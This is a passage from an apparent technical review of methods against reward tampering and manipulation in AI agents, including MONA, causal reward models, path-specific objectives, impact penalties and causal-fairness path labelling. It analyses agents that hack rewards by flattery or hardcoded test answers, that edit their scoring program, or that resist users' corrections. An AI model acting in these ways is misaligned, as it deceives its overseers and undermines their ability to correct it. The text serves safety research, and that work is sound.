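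The loan experiment also shows how the cut path can reopen. The researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with a frozen copy of a model, which made the decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as approval. The agent learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the tone influenced the frozen model. The new path ran from summary to decision to approval within what counted as a single step for the agent. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and bases the approval on it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

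#### The cost in performance

In theory, myopia need not reduce performance. *MONA* proves that if the forecast equals the value of the best possible policy, the agent's behaviour is optimal. If the forecast is the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA may therefore do better than imitation, which can only match the expert.

MONA's drawback is that an agent can fail to learn good plans because the overseer doesn't understand them. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer who agreed would have given the move a low forecast, and a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. In Go this would be purely a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But where the reward is unreliable, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or a way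 of fooling the scorer, and MONA gives up both. In 2025 the paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacking.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that work within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Shorter steps are easier for an overseer to check, but they require more forecasts. Decoupled approval addresses some single-step tricks because it removes the gain from an action that tampers with its own rating.

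### Reward models that ignore irrelevant features

Decoupled approval and MONA change how feedback reaches the agent. Other methods cut paths inside the scoring rule. For language models, this rule is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. A reward model may learn that people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, and the language model can then raise its score by adding length or flattery.

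Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe this with a causal graph. The prompt and answer determine some features that ought to affect the score and others that ought not to, and an ordinary reward model has arrows from both groups to the score. Their method cuts the second arrow in three steps:

1. An encoder divides the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts, and the score depends only on the first.
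2. A second scorer tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the encoder to make this scorer fail.
3. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.

The scoring layer never receives the second part, so no baseline value is needed to replace the cut arrow. In experiments on mathematics and dialogue, Yang and colleagues found that the reward model predicted preferences more accurately, that its scores depended less on length and flattery, and that language models trained on it performed better. However, the training objective doesn't mark length as irrelevant. If raters consistently favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so training can lead the encoder to keep it in the first part.

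*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains the reward model more directly on what to ignore. A language model rewrites answers so that only irrelevant features change, and the reward model trains on the two versions as a tie. The paper reports that adding these ties made the reward model more robust than training only on pairs with relevant differences. The rewriting has to be accurate, since changing an irrelevant feature can also change a relevant one. For example, it is hard to halve an answer's length without removing some of its content.

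*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does not need rewritten answers. It requires only that the part of the input it keeps for scoring be statistically independent of features such as length. Any score that ignores length meets this condition, but a score can also meet it and still depend on length. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to long answers on half of all prompts and to short answers on the other half. Its scores are independent of length overall, yet changing the length of any answer changes its score.

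All three methods repair a faulty scoring rule, but none changes the agent's influence over it. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a successful repair would correct the starting weights but leave the tiles that flip them. An agent that can edit the reward model's file, or replace the number it returns, gains just as much from doing so no matter how well the model ignores length. Decoupled approval has the opposite limitation. If the supervisor overrates long answers, the agent will learn to write them without tampering.

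Flattery can involve both problems. If a flattering answer scores too highly because the reward model has learned to reward flattery, a causal reward model can remove the gain. If flattery also makes users more lenient, and developers train the next reward model on those users' ratings, the agent has influenced the rule. The new ratings then reflect the users' real preferences, and a method that looks for features irrelevant to those preferences cannot detect that the agent produced them.

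## Influence that remains after the incentive is removed

A path-specific objective removes the reward for changing the scoring rule but doesn't penalise the change, so an agent may still change the rule while pursuing something else. In the quality-and-weight example, if action A's quality were 4 instead of 3, its effect through quality would rise from 2 to 3, above B's 2.5. The agent would then pick A, which also doubles the real weight.

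A would score 3 whether it doubled the weight, multiplied it by a hundred or set it to zero. Suppose the agent could also take a careful version of A that leaves the weight alone but achieves only quality 3.9. This version would score 2.9, so the agent would still pick A rather than give up a tenth of a unit of quality to keep the rule intact.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain control incentives by imagining that an agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a chosen variable, and the other has all the remaining effects. In these terms, a path-specific score fixes the copy that acts through the weight at its default and lets the agent choose the other. The real agent has only one action, so the action it picks to improve quality also determines the weight.

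### Cat posts and panda posts

A comment below Armstrong and Gorman's post illustrates what the cut does achieve. A recommender picks five posts to show a user one after another, aiming to get as many clicks as possible. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the site. They click on the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but doing so makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

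Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ = 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the designer cuts the path through the user's opinions, every panda post has a 0.4 chance of a click, and the five score 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ = 0.66. The path-specific recommender therefore shows cats. It gives up about half of the clicks and doesn't change users' opinions of pandas.

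This result depends on users initially preferring cats. Suppose the first panda post gets a click with probability 0.6 instead:

| Posts shown | Real clicks | Clicks with opinions held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts, first click 40% likely | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Five panda posts, first click 60% likely | 3.00 | 1.38 |

In the last row, pandas score highest even with opinions held fixed, so the path-specific recommender shows them, and 60% of users become devoted to pandas. The cut stops the recommender from choosing pandas for their effect on opinions, but not from choosing them for other reasons. According to the comment, if every available post changes opinions, no method of choosing among them can prevent the influence.

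The calculation also requires a model of each user's original opinions, and a single user's clicks are rarely enough to build it. A company would have to pool data from many users, which makes it hard to separate the opinions they started with from those they acquired on the site. Carey and colleagues suggest learning to predict clicks from a single post per user, but according to the comment, this would leave much less training data.

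### Stability

The remaining influence is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet.

Computer security makes a similar distinction between accidental and deliberate damage. A program may require users to type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their files. This prevents most accidental deletions but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete the files. A secret password would protect against both. Path-specific objectives are meant for states that, like files protected only by the typed command, are hard to damage by accident but easy to damage on purpose.

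One harmful accident shows that a state is unstable, but showing that a state is stable is much harder, because the claim covers everything the agent might do for other reasons. Delicate states are manipulable by definition, so some course of action would harm them, and an agent could take it by accident while doing something else. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question of degree. At best, a designer can collect evidence that a particular agent's expected behaviour is unlikely to cause harm. This evidence may not apply to a more capable agent, or to the same agent in a new job, since either may act in untested ways.

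On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, stability depends on the layout. If the tile for the rock weight lay on the shortest route to the diamonds, an agent that ignored the weights would flip the rock weight every time it passed. If the tile were in a far corner, the agent would probably never touch it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability is a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as people's political preferences. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, is more cautious and leaves open when stability holds, both for users' opinions and for other proposed uses of path-specific objectives, such as removing an AI system's incentive to acquire computing power.

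Side effects may also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user whose current views make the content that would radicalise them the most interesting to them. A recommender optimised only to interest this user will radicalise them as reliably as one optimised to do so. Carey and colleagues make the related point that removing the incentive to control one variable means little in practice if an incentive to control a proxy for it leads to the same decisions.

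### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on an unstable state, using a simulation of content recommendation built by Krueger and colleagues. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a set of preferences, the probabilities of clicking on each type of article. At every step, a small neural network receives the types of user that have arrived and picks an article type for each. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

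The recommendations change the users in two ways. A click increases the loyalty of that type of user, and every user becomes slightly more interested in the type of article they saw, even if they didn't click. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service but not to set out to change what users like.

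The networks learned by gradient descent over 2,000 steps, and population-based training selected among them every ten steps. This selection can favour networks that make their users more predictable, so Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to it. They ranked the networks by how well each would have done if users' preferences had followed the fixed, policy or state baseline. For comparison, they ran ordinary training, context swapping and a policy that recommended at random. They used 100 random seeds.

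Compared with ordinary training, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences, and recommendations remained about as accurate. Loyalty changed at about the same rate, as intended, because the objective still rewarded networks for increasing it.

Preferences still drifted, even under the random policy, which learns nothing and has no incentives. Users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see, so an accurate recommender increases the drift by showing them the same thing more often. With ten types of article, random recommendations show a user's favourite about a tenth of the time, while a perfectly accurate recommender would show it every time and so reinforce it ten times as often. Removing the incentive to change preferences can't remove this drift, because accurate recommendations cause it whether or not the recommender has that incentive.

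Context swapping also looked effective at first, because moving networks between environments slowed their learning and less accurate recommendations caused less drift. Later in training, swapping acted as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a network generalise, so accuracy improved and preferences drifted more. A method may therefore appear to reduce manipulation when it has only made the agent worse at its task, which is a reason to report drift and accuracy together.

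The experiment shows that the cut can reduce a shift in preferences without making recommendations worse. It can't show how much real users would benefit, since the researchers chose the rule for how preferences change. They also had no "oracle" score like the one in the barging example, because they did not claim to know which preferences users should have.

### Incentives to have an impact

Control incentives cover only influence that is a means to higher utility, so they can't describe side effects. Carey defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers influence of either kind. The definition needs a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c greater than zero. An agent has an incentive to impact a variable W if every optimal policy π satisfies

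$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta(W_{\pi},\, W_{\pi'})\,\big] > c.$$

Here W_π is the value of the variable W when the agent follows π, and W_π′ is its value under the baseline with the same noise. The agent cannot behave optimally without moving W a certain distance from W_π′.

In the modified quality-and-weight example, let the baseline be the default action and let distance be the difference in weight. An agent scored through quality alone has only one optimal action, A, which raises the weight from 1 to 2. The distance is 1, so the agent has an impact incentive on the weight for any threshold below 1. It has no control incentive, because the weight doesn't affect its score. If the agent could do equally good work without changing the weight, that action would also be optimal, and the impact incentive would disappear. The agent might still choose A, since both actions would score the same.

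As with control incentives, the graph shows when an impact incentive is possible. The variable doesn't have to lie on a path to utility. The decision only has to affect both the variable and utility, which it can do along separate paths:

- action → weight
- action → quality → score

In Carey's proof, if the decision cannot affect the variable, the variable has the same value under every policy and the distance is zero. If the decision cannot affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If the decision can affect both, Carey constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both the variable and utility copy it. The optimal decision then sets the variable to 1, while a baseline decision of 0 sets it to 0, so there is an impact incentive.

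Under a path-specific objective, the action can still affect the real weight, so the graph allows an impact incentive whenever the action also affects the score. A designer can rule out this incentive from the graph only by removing the real arrow from action to weight, for example by running the scoring program on a machine the agent cannot reach. If the arrow remains, the graph doesn't show how large the impact would be.

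An influence classed as a side effect can still be systematic and harmful. Carey gives the example of a Q-learning agent, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. If the analyst treats the whole system as the agent and its reward as the utility, the agent has a control incentive on the next state of its environment. If the analyst instead treats only the component that picks actions as the agent, and the estimates as its utility, the effect on the next state is a side effect of picking the action with the highest estimate. The physical system is the same under both descriptions and shapes its environment equally well.

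Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic systems, where one component chooses actions and another scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it has no control incentive under the single-agent definition. A designer could therefore remove a control incentive from the analysis, without changing the system, by changing which components count as the agent. The absence of a control incentive is reassuring only if the rest of the system, including whatever produces the scores, does not adapt in a way that rewards the same influence.

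### Penalising the change

A designer can penalise side effects to limit them. In the modified example, suppose the score is the effect through quality minus β for each unit of change in the weight. Action A scores 3 − β and B scores 2.5, so the agent picks B if β is above 0.5. Without the path-specific cut, A's total effect would be 4 × 2 − 1 = 7, and β would have to exceed 4.5 for the agent to pick B. The cut removes the gain from tampering, so the penalty only has to outweigh the difference in quality.

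In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a penalty for recommenders. They listed some preference changes that they were willing to treat as safe and penalised departures from those, without trying to say which changes are bad. One safe option was for preferences to stay as they were at the start. Another was for them to develop as they would under random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. Random recommendations only approximate having no recommender, and the random policy in the previous experiment also changed what users liked.

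Their measure of distance asks how much users would value the same items if their preferences had followed the safe course. Let x_t be the item a user picks at step t, u_t the user's actual preferences, and u_t^safe the safe ones. Each is a list of numbers, and multiplying the item by the preferences gives the item's value to that user. The distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big].$$

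If a user now values their choices at 5 but would have valued them at 1, that step adds 4. The penalised recommender maximises the value of its items under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that the available content can satisfy. Some preferences also make users' choices more predictable, which gives a long-term recommender a reason to steer people towards them. The table gives the average total value of the items users picked over an episode:

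| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scored highest on actual preferences, but its users ended up choosing items that had negative value under their initial preferences. The penalty raised the values under initial and natural preferences to 6.21 and 4.57, and reduced the value under actual preferences by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company might consider it substantial.

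The myopic recommender in the first row has no incentive to shift users' preferences for later gain. Yet its users' choices were worth only about a third as much under their initial preferences as under their actual ones, which suggests that it shifted their preferences as a side effect. The penalised long-term recommender did much better on both safe measures, although it was free to plan ahead. In this simulation, penalising the shift protected users' earlier preferences better than using myopia to remove the incentive for it.

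These results used the true rules for how the simulated users change. A real company would have to learn those rules from records of what it recommended and what people chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,500 such histories, each ten steps long, and used it to train new recommenders. When they evaluated these recommenders on the true simulated users, the three values added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model overestimated the totals for unpenalised recommenders but still gave the penalised ones higher totals.

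The method assumes a known relationship between what people prefer and what they choose. The simulated users are probably also much simpler than real ones, whose preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on the available content. A model of this kind would also be useful for a path-specific objective, since both approaches require predicting preferences that a user never had.

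### Whether to ignore influence or penalise it

A penalty gives the agent a new reason to control the delicate state. In Carroll and colleagues' objective, users still choose items according to their real preferences, so the recommender can get more reward by keeping those preferences close to the safe ones. They acknowledge that optimising only for the initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people from changing. Ward and colleagues describe the difference this way: an agent under an impact measure tries not to influence the state, while an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence it.

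This matters for reward tampering because a user's correction also changes the scoring rule. Suppose that in the modified example the weight doubles under A because the user sees the better work and decides it deserves more. The agent could do the same work and also prevent the user from changing the weight. Under a path-specific objective, both actions score 3, so the agent has no reason to interfere. With a penalty, allowing the change scores 3 − β and preventing it scores 3, so the agent prevents it.

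A penalty may also lead the agent to reverse a correction. If the designer of the rocks-and-diamonds grid penalises distance from the initial, wrong weights, an agent that has passed the user gains by stepping on both weight tiles to restore those weights. The same incentive would be useful after an accident, because it would give the agent a reason to repair the rule. A stepwise inaction baseline avoids the incentive to undo corrections, but Flo notes in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter that it also removes the incentive to offset unwanted delayed effects already under way.

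DeepMind Safety Research's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compares penalties that count change in either direction with penalties that count only decreases, such as the loss of states the agent could previously have reached. A penalty on decreases alone would apply to an agent that lowers the weight but not to one that raises it. Because changing a scoring rule in either direction can be tampering, the designer would need to count both.

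An impact measure that compares the same case under two policies needs a counterfactual value, as a path-specific effect does, so it also has the problem of matching two worlds. Carey points out that a designer can avoid this by comparing the overall distribution of the delicate variable under each policy, which experiments can measure. But this misses changes that cancel out across cases. In the earlier coding example, the reviewer's weight is 3 for successful programs and 1 for failures. If the standard method solves half the tasks and a new method solves only the other half, the weight changes by 2 on every task but its distribution stays the same, so a penalty based on the distribution would be zero.

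Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the concern is that an agent will deliberately manipulate something, and other changes are acceptable or even welcome. Carey recommends an impact measure when the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any departure from that, whatever its cause. In Carey's example, politically motivated content creators are making a platform's users extreme. A recommender with a path-specific objective has no incentive to intervene, while one with an impact measure has an incentive to suppress the content. Ward and colleagues also note that path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers, and that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

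Whether to penalize changes to a reward process or use a path-specific objective depends on whether anyone is supposed to change the process while the agent is working. If a scoring program should stay unchanged for a whole training run, a penalty for changing it does not conflict with what the designer wants. The penalty has to come from a program the agent can't alter, or the agent could remove the penalty when it changes the scoring program. If users are expected to correct the scoring program during the run, a penalty on all changes would give the agent a reason to resist their corrections. The path-specific objective avoids this conflict, but the designer then has to guard against accidental damage in other ways, such as restricting the agent's access to the scoring program or keeping a clean copy to restore.

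## Deciding which causal paths are legitimate

Computing a path-specific objective requires a causal diagram and a list of the paths to cut. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that choosing which variables are delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Two designers can therefore cut different paths in the same system and train agents that behave differently.

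### One evaluator, drawn with one node or two

Suppose an agent writes a report on its work, and its reward is the rating it receives. An automatic check contributes C points for correct calculations. A human evaluator contributes K points for what the report helps them understand and F points out of goodwill if it flatters them:

$$R = C + K + F$$

The default is a brief report. The agent can instead explain its work, flatter the evaluator, or write a dense report with more calculations that the evaluator can't follow.

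| Report | Calculations (C) | Understanding (K) | Goodwill (F) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief (default) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanatory | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Flattering | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Dense | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

A coarse diagram has a single node for the evaluator's state of mind, so the designer must keep or cut all the paths through it together. A finer diagram has one node for understanding and another for goodwill. The next table gives each report's path-specific effect relative to the brief report.

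| What the designer cuts | Explanatory | Flattering | Dense | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | Flattering |
| The path through the evaluator's state | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Dense |
| The path through goodwill only | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Explanatory |

If a single node in the causal diagram covers both flattery and making work understandable, cutting the path through it stops the agent from gaining by flattery but also removes its reason to make its work understandable. Giving each its own node lets the designer cut only the path through flattery.

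Both diagrams are accurate. The single node can stand for the pair (K, F), and the two diagrams then make the same predictions about how each report affects the rating. Records of reports and ratings therefore can't show which diagram to use, although the choice determines which report the agent writes.

### Whether informing and flattering can be separated

The finer diagram adds the assumption that a report affects understanding and goodwill through separate mechanisms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, call this assumption modularity. They quote the philosopher James Woodward's test for it, which is whether each mechanism could in principle change independently of the other.

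A designer can sometimes check this directly by removing the compliments from a flattering report, giving the two versions to different groups of evaluators, and asking both groups factual questions about the work. If the groups understand the work equally well but the group that read the compliments rates it higher, the compliments affect goodwill separately from understanding. This would justify drawing two nodes, at least for compliments of that kind.

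Other sentences are harder to divide. "You were right to suspect the pump" tells the evaluator what failed and also pleases them. The agent could write "the pump failed" instead, but the evaluator would then not learn that their own diagnosis was correct, which might help them with the next fault. Here goodwill comes from the information itself, so the diagram needs an arrow from understanding to goodwill:

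- report → understanding → goodwill → rating

The designer must decide whether to keep this path. An evaluator who becomes more generous after learning that the agent does careful work may be giving it trust it has earned, while one who does so after learning that the agent shares their political views is probably making a mistake. The causal graph can't distinguish these cases because its arrows are the same in both. Cutting the arrow from understanding to goodwill would also make understanding a recanting witness, so if the rating were not a simple sum, experiments might not be able to identify the score.

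Some pairs of variables may not be separable even in principle. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with a diagram in which being Catholic causes a person to believe the pope is infallible. They argue that if papal infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, it can't also be a separate effect of Catholicism. Individual Catholics may reject the doctrine, but a Catholicism without it would be a different religion and might affect other things differently. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion.

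Trust may be part of understanding. An evaluator who accepts a finding on the agent's word is, in doing so, trusting the agent. If a diagram draws acceptance and trust as two nodes, the designer can compute a score for an evaluator who accepts the finding on the agent's word without trusting the agent, but no such evaluator could exist. A separate node therefore makes sense for compliments, which an editor can delete, but is hard to justify for trust.

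### Fair and unfair paths in admissions and hiring

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had to make the same choice some years earlier. They wanted to know when a protected attribute, such as sex or race, influences a decision in an unacceptable way. Their standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount, the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual diagram has two paths:

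- gender → admission
- gender → choice of department → admission

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the modeller label variables as resolving variables or proxies. A resolving variable, which could be department choice, is one that the attribute influences in a way the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. A proxy, such as a person's name, is closely related to the attribute, and the modeller thinks it should not affect the decision.

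Kilbertus and colleagues describe two opposite defaults based on these labels. Under the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The researchers note that judging each path separately would be more comprehensive, but consider it tedious in practice.

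The two defaults differ in how they treat a path that nobody considered, which also matters for reward tampering. Farquhar and colleagues' approach corresponds to the benevolent default. The designer lists the delicate variables and everything else counts as robust, so the agent can exploit any path the designer forgot. *MONA* is closer to the skeptic default, because it cuts every path through later states and relies on an overseer to restore credit for good plans.

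Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based only on observed data can generally determine whether a predictor is discriminatory in their sense, even after the modeller has chosen the resolving variables. Two different causal graphs can produce identical data even when only one contains an unresolved path, so data alone can't replace the diagram.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, classify whole paths as allowed or disallowed. They define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along disallowed paths, which generalises the employment-law test that Pearl discussed. Their method looks for the probability distribution that is closest to the real one while keeping this effect at zero or within chosen limits, and uses it to make predictions. They call the choice of paths "a domain specific issue". For example, a fitness test may be appropriate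 for construction workers but not for accountants, so the path gender → test result → hiring may be acceptable for construction jobs and discriminatory for accounting jobs. They judge definitions of fairness by human intuition about examples.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Their method corrects the variables that the unfair paths have affected. Suppose a model predicts a test score of 70 for one group and 65 for another, and the modeller attributes the gap to an unfair path. An applicant from the second group who scored 60 is 5 points below that group's prediction. The method subtracts the same 5 points from 70 instead, which gives a corrected score of 65.

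The correction depends on the modeller's view that the gap is unfair, and researchers have labelled even the Berkeley example differently. Chiappa and Gillam state that the effect of gender through department choice "is not unfair". *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) accepts this effect if the choice was under the applicant's control. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) point out that the path could be fair if the question is the college's responsibility but unfair if it is society's, since discouragement may have kept women out of some departments. If the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women preferred, its part of the path would be unfair too. They add in a footnote that a path may be only partially fair, a case they leave out for simplicity. This case applies to the evaluator's single node, which carries both information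 and flattery.

Later research has made these methods easier to compute without changing where the labels come from. *SPARC* (2024), for example, still starts from a given set of unfair paths.

### Objections to the labels, and replies

Critics object that the moral judgement comes from the labels, though the causal analysis appears to supply it. A 2020 essay in Phenomenal World argues that the distinction between direct and indirect effects of race is "inherently ambiguous" until someone has explained what race is and what makes racial discrimination wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar point about Berkeley. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially, and part of why people worry about sex discrimination at all, so a diagram that treats it as a separate effect of sex misdescribes the problem.

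Labelling the paths correctly may not be enough to settle whether a decision is fair. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses a trial system that bases its decisions partly on income. If discrimination lowers the incomes of one race, the path from race through income to the verdict is objectionable. If the incomes are instead lower because many members of that race choose a modest life for cultural reasons, the path from race to income may no longer be objectionable, but it still seems unfair for a court to treat these people worse because of that choice.

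Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a practical objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. In their example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect a college applicant's test score through both academic preparation and access to test coaching. An admissions committee may want to keep the influence of preparation and remove the influence of coaching, but it sees only one score, which reflects both. They also prove that, for a wide range of goals, causal fairness rules almost always lead to policies that are worse for everyone involved than some policy without the rule. In the college example, the rules produce fewer graduates and a less diverse student body than the college could otherwise achieve. One prominent definition requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

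This result applies only partly to reward tampering. The proof compares policies by utility functions that express what the people involved actually want. Path-specific objectives are meant for designers who lack such a function, so a lower reward isn't enough to show that the cut made people worse off. The objection is stronger when the designer could measure the desired outcome directly, for example by testing how well evaluators understand the agent's work.

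Supporters of causal fairness mostly accept that the labels are moral judgements. Kilbertus's later work, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes "deliberate judgment calls" about causal influences as central to the proposal. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) argues that causal language can make such value judgements more explicit. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (Weinberger, 2021) defends experiments that change a signal of race, such as the name on a job application. It grants that what counts as such a signal depends partly on sociological and normative questions, but holds that causal tests can still detect discrimination once they account for these questions.

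Another way to decide which paths are legitimate is to follow the law. Under the principle of business necessity, American employment law may allow an employer to use a variable that is correlated with race or sex if it is relevant to the job. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) calculates how much of a disparity comes from paths that this principle does not cover. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong business necessity, so a path can be permitted to different degrees.

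Designers of AI agents rarely have comparable law to rely on. The nearest substitute is a written statement of what the agent may do, like the intended conditions that Everitt and colleagues use to define tampering. Designers do have one advantage over fairness researchers, because an agent's action is easy to change and they can often observe what follows, whereas it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean. The remaining difficulties concern the variables between action and reward, where mistakes can have serious consequences. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) warns that slight errors in a causal model can significantly change conclusions about fairness.

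### Eight objectives for people whose preferences change

The choice is especially hard when the delicate variable is what a person wants, because the person's judgement of the influence may change along with it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies this with a modified Markov decision process. Besides the state of the world s, the model has a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate things. Each action can change both:

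$$(s_{t+1},\ \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The value of a step is R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), so the same step can be good under one θ and bad under another. To define a best policy, the designer has to choose a θ. The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

In its main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the recommender then does nothing, he returns to his original preferences. Bob would want the recommender never to show him conspiracy theories before he is influenced, and always to show them afterward.

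The paper compares eight objectives for such problems:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Rewards any influence the person approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person unhappy |
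| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improvements that depend on the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | May allow little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, with later steps ignored | Misses delayed harm and reduces capability |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set is correct |
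| ParetoUD | All those the person could reach | May allow only inaction |

Real-time reward leads to influence that Bob initially opposes. If inaction counts as 0, showing three conspiracies in a row earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the recommender shows them. The paper proves a more general result for people with two possible sets of preferences, where a system can irreversibly switch a person from one set to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the switch than without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy causes the switch.

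Final reward is even more permissive, because a single conspiracy converts Bob, who then values it at +100 in retrospect. The paper suggests that standard training on human feedback resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Such training may therefore reward a language model for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The flattering report in the earlier example would earn reward for the same reason.

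Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracies, but it fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he does, he will dislike the life and value each step at −10. An assistant that keeps using Derek's initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him in that life even though he dislikes it.

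Scoring by natural shifts doesn't solve this. Without the assistant, Derek would never have become a poet but would still have wanted to be one, so the assistant again pushes him into it. The paper classes Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives with this approach. The assistant gets no credit for changing Derek's preferences, but it does get credit for making him a poet, and living as a poet changes his preferences anyway, so they are not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

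A myopic system avoids some plans of this kind because it ignores their later benefits, but it also ignores later drawbacks. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns more now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon avoids it. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove some kinds of influence and encourage others.

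A privileged reward avoids all this if the designer picks the right preferences, but picking them is the original problem. Even with a good choice, the person may not keep those preferences. If Derek's ambition is the privileged preference, the assistant satisfies it by making him a poet, and he then loses that ambition.

The remaining two objectives are more cautious. Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that changes how the person's preferences would naturally develop, which would rule out much of what a tutor or therapist does. ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", permits influence if the person would be at least as well off as under inaction according to every θ they could reach:

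$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The system selects a passing policy that no other passing policy can improve on for one θ without making things worse for another. In Bob's case, showing him any conspiracy content is worse by his original preferences, so only inaction passes. Such a system can do less as a person's possible preferences diverge.

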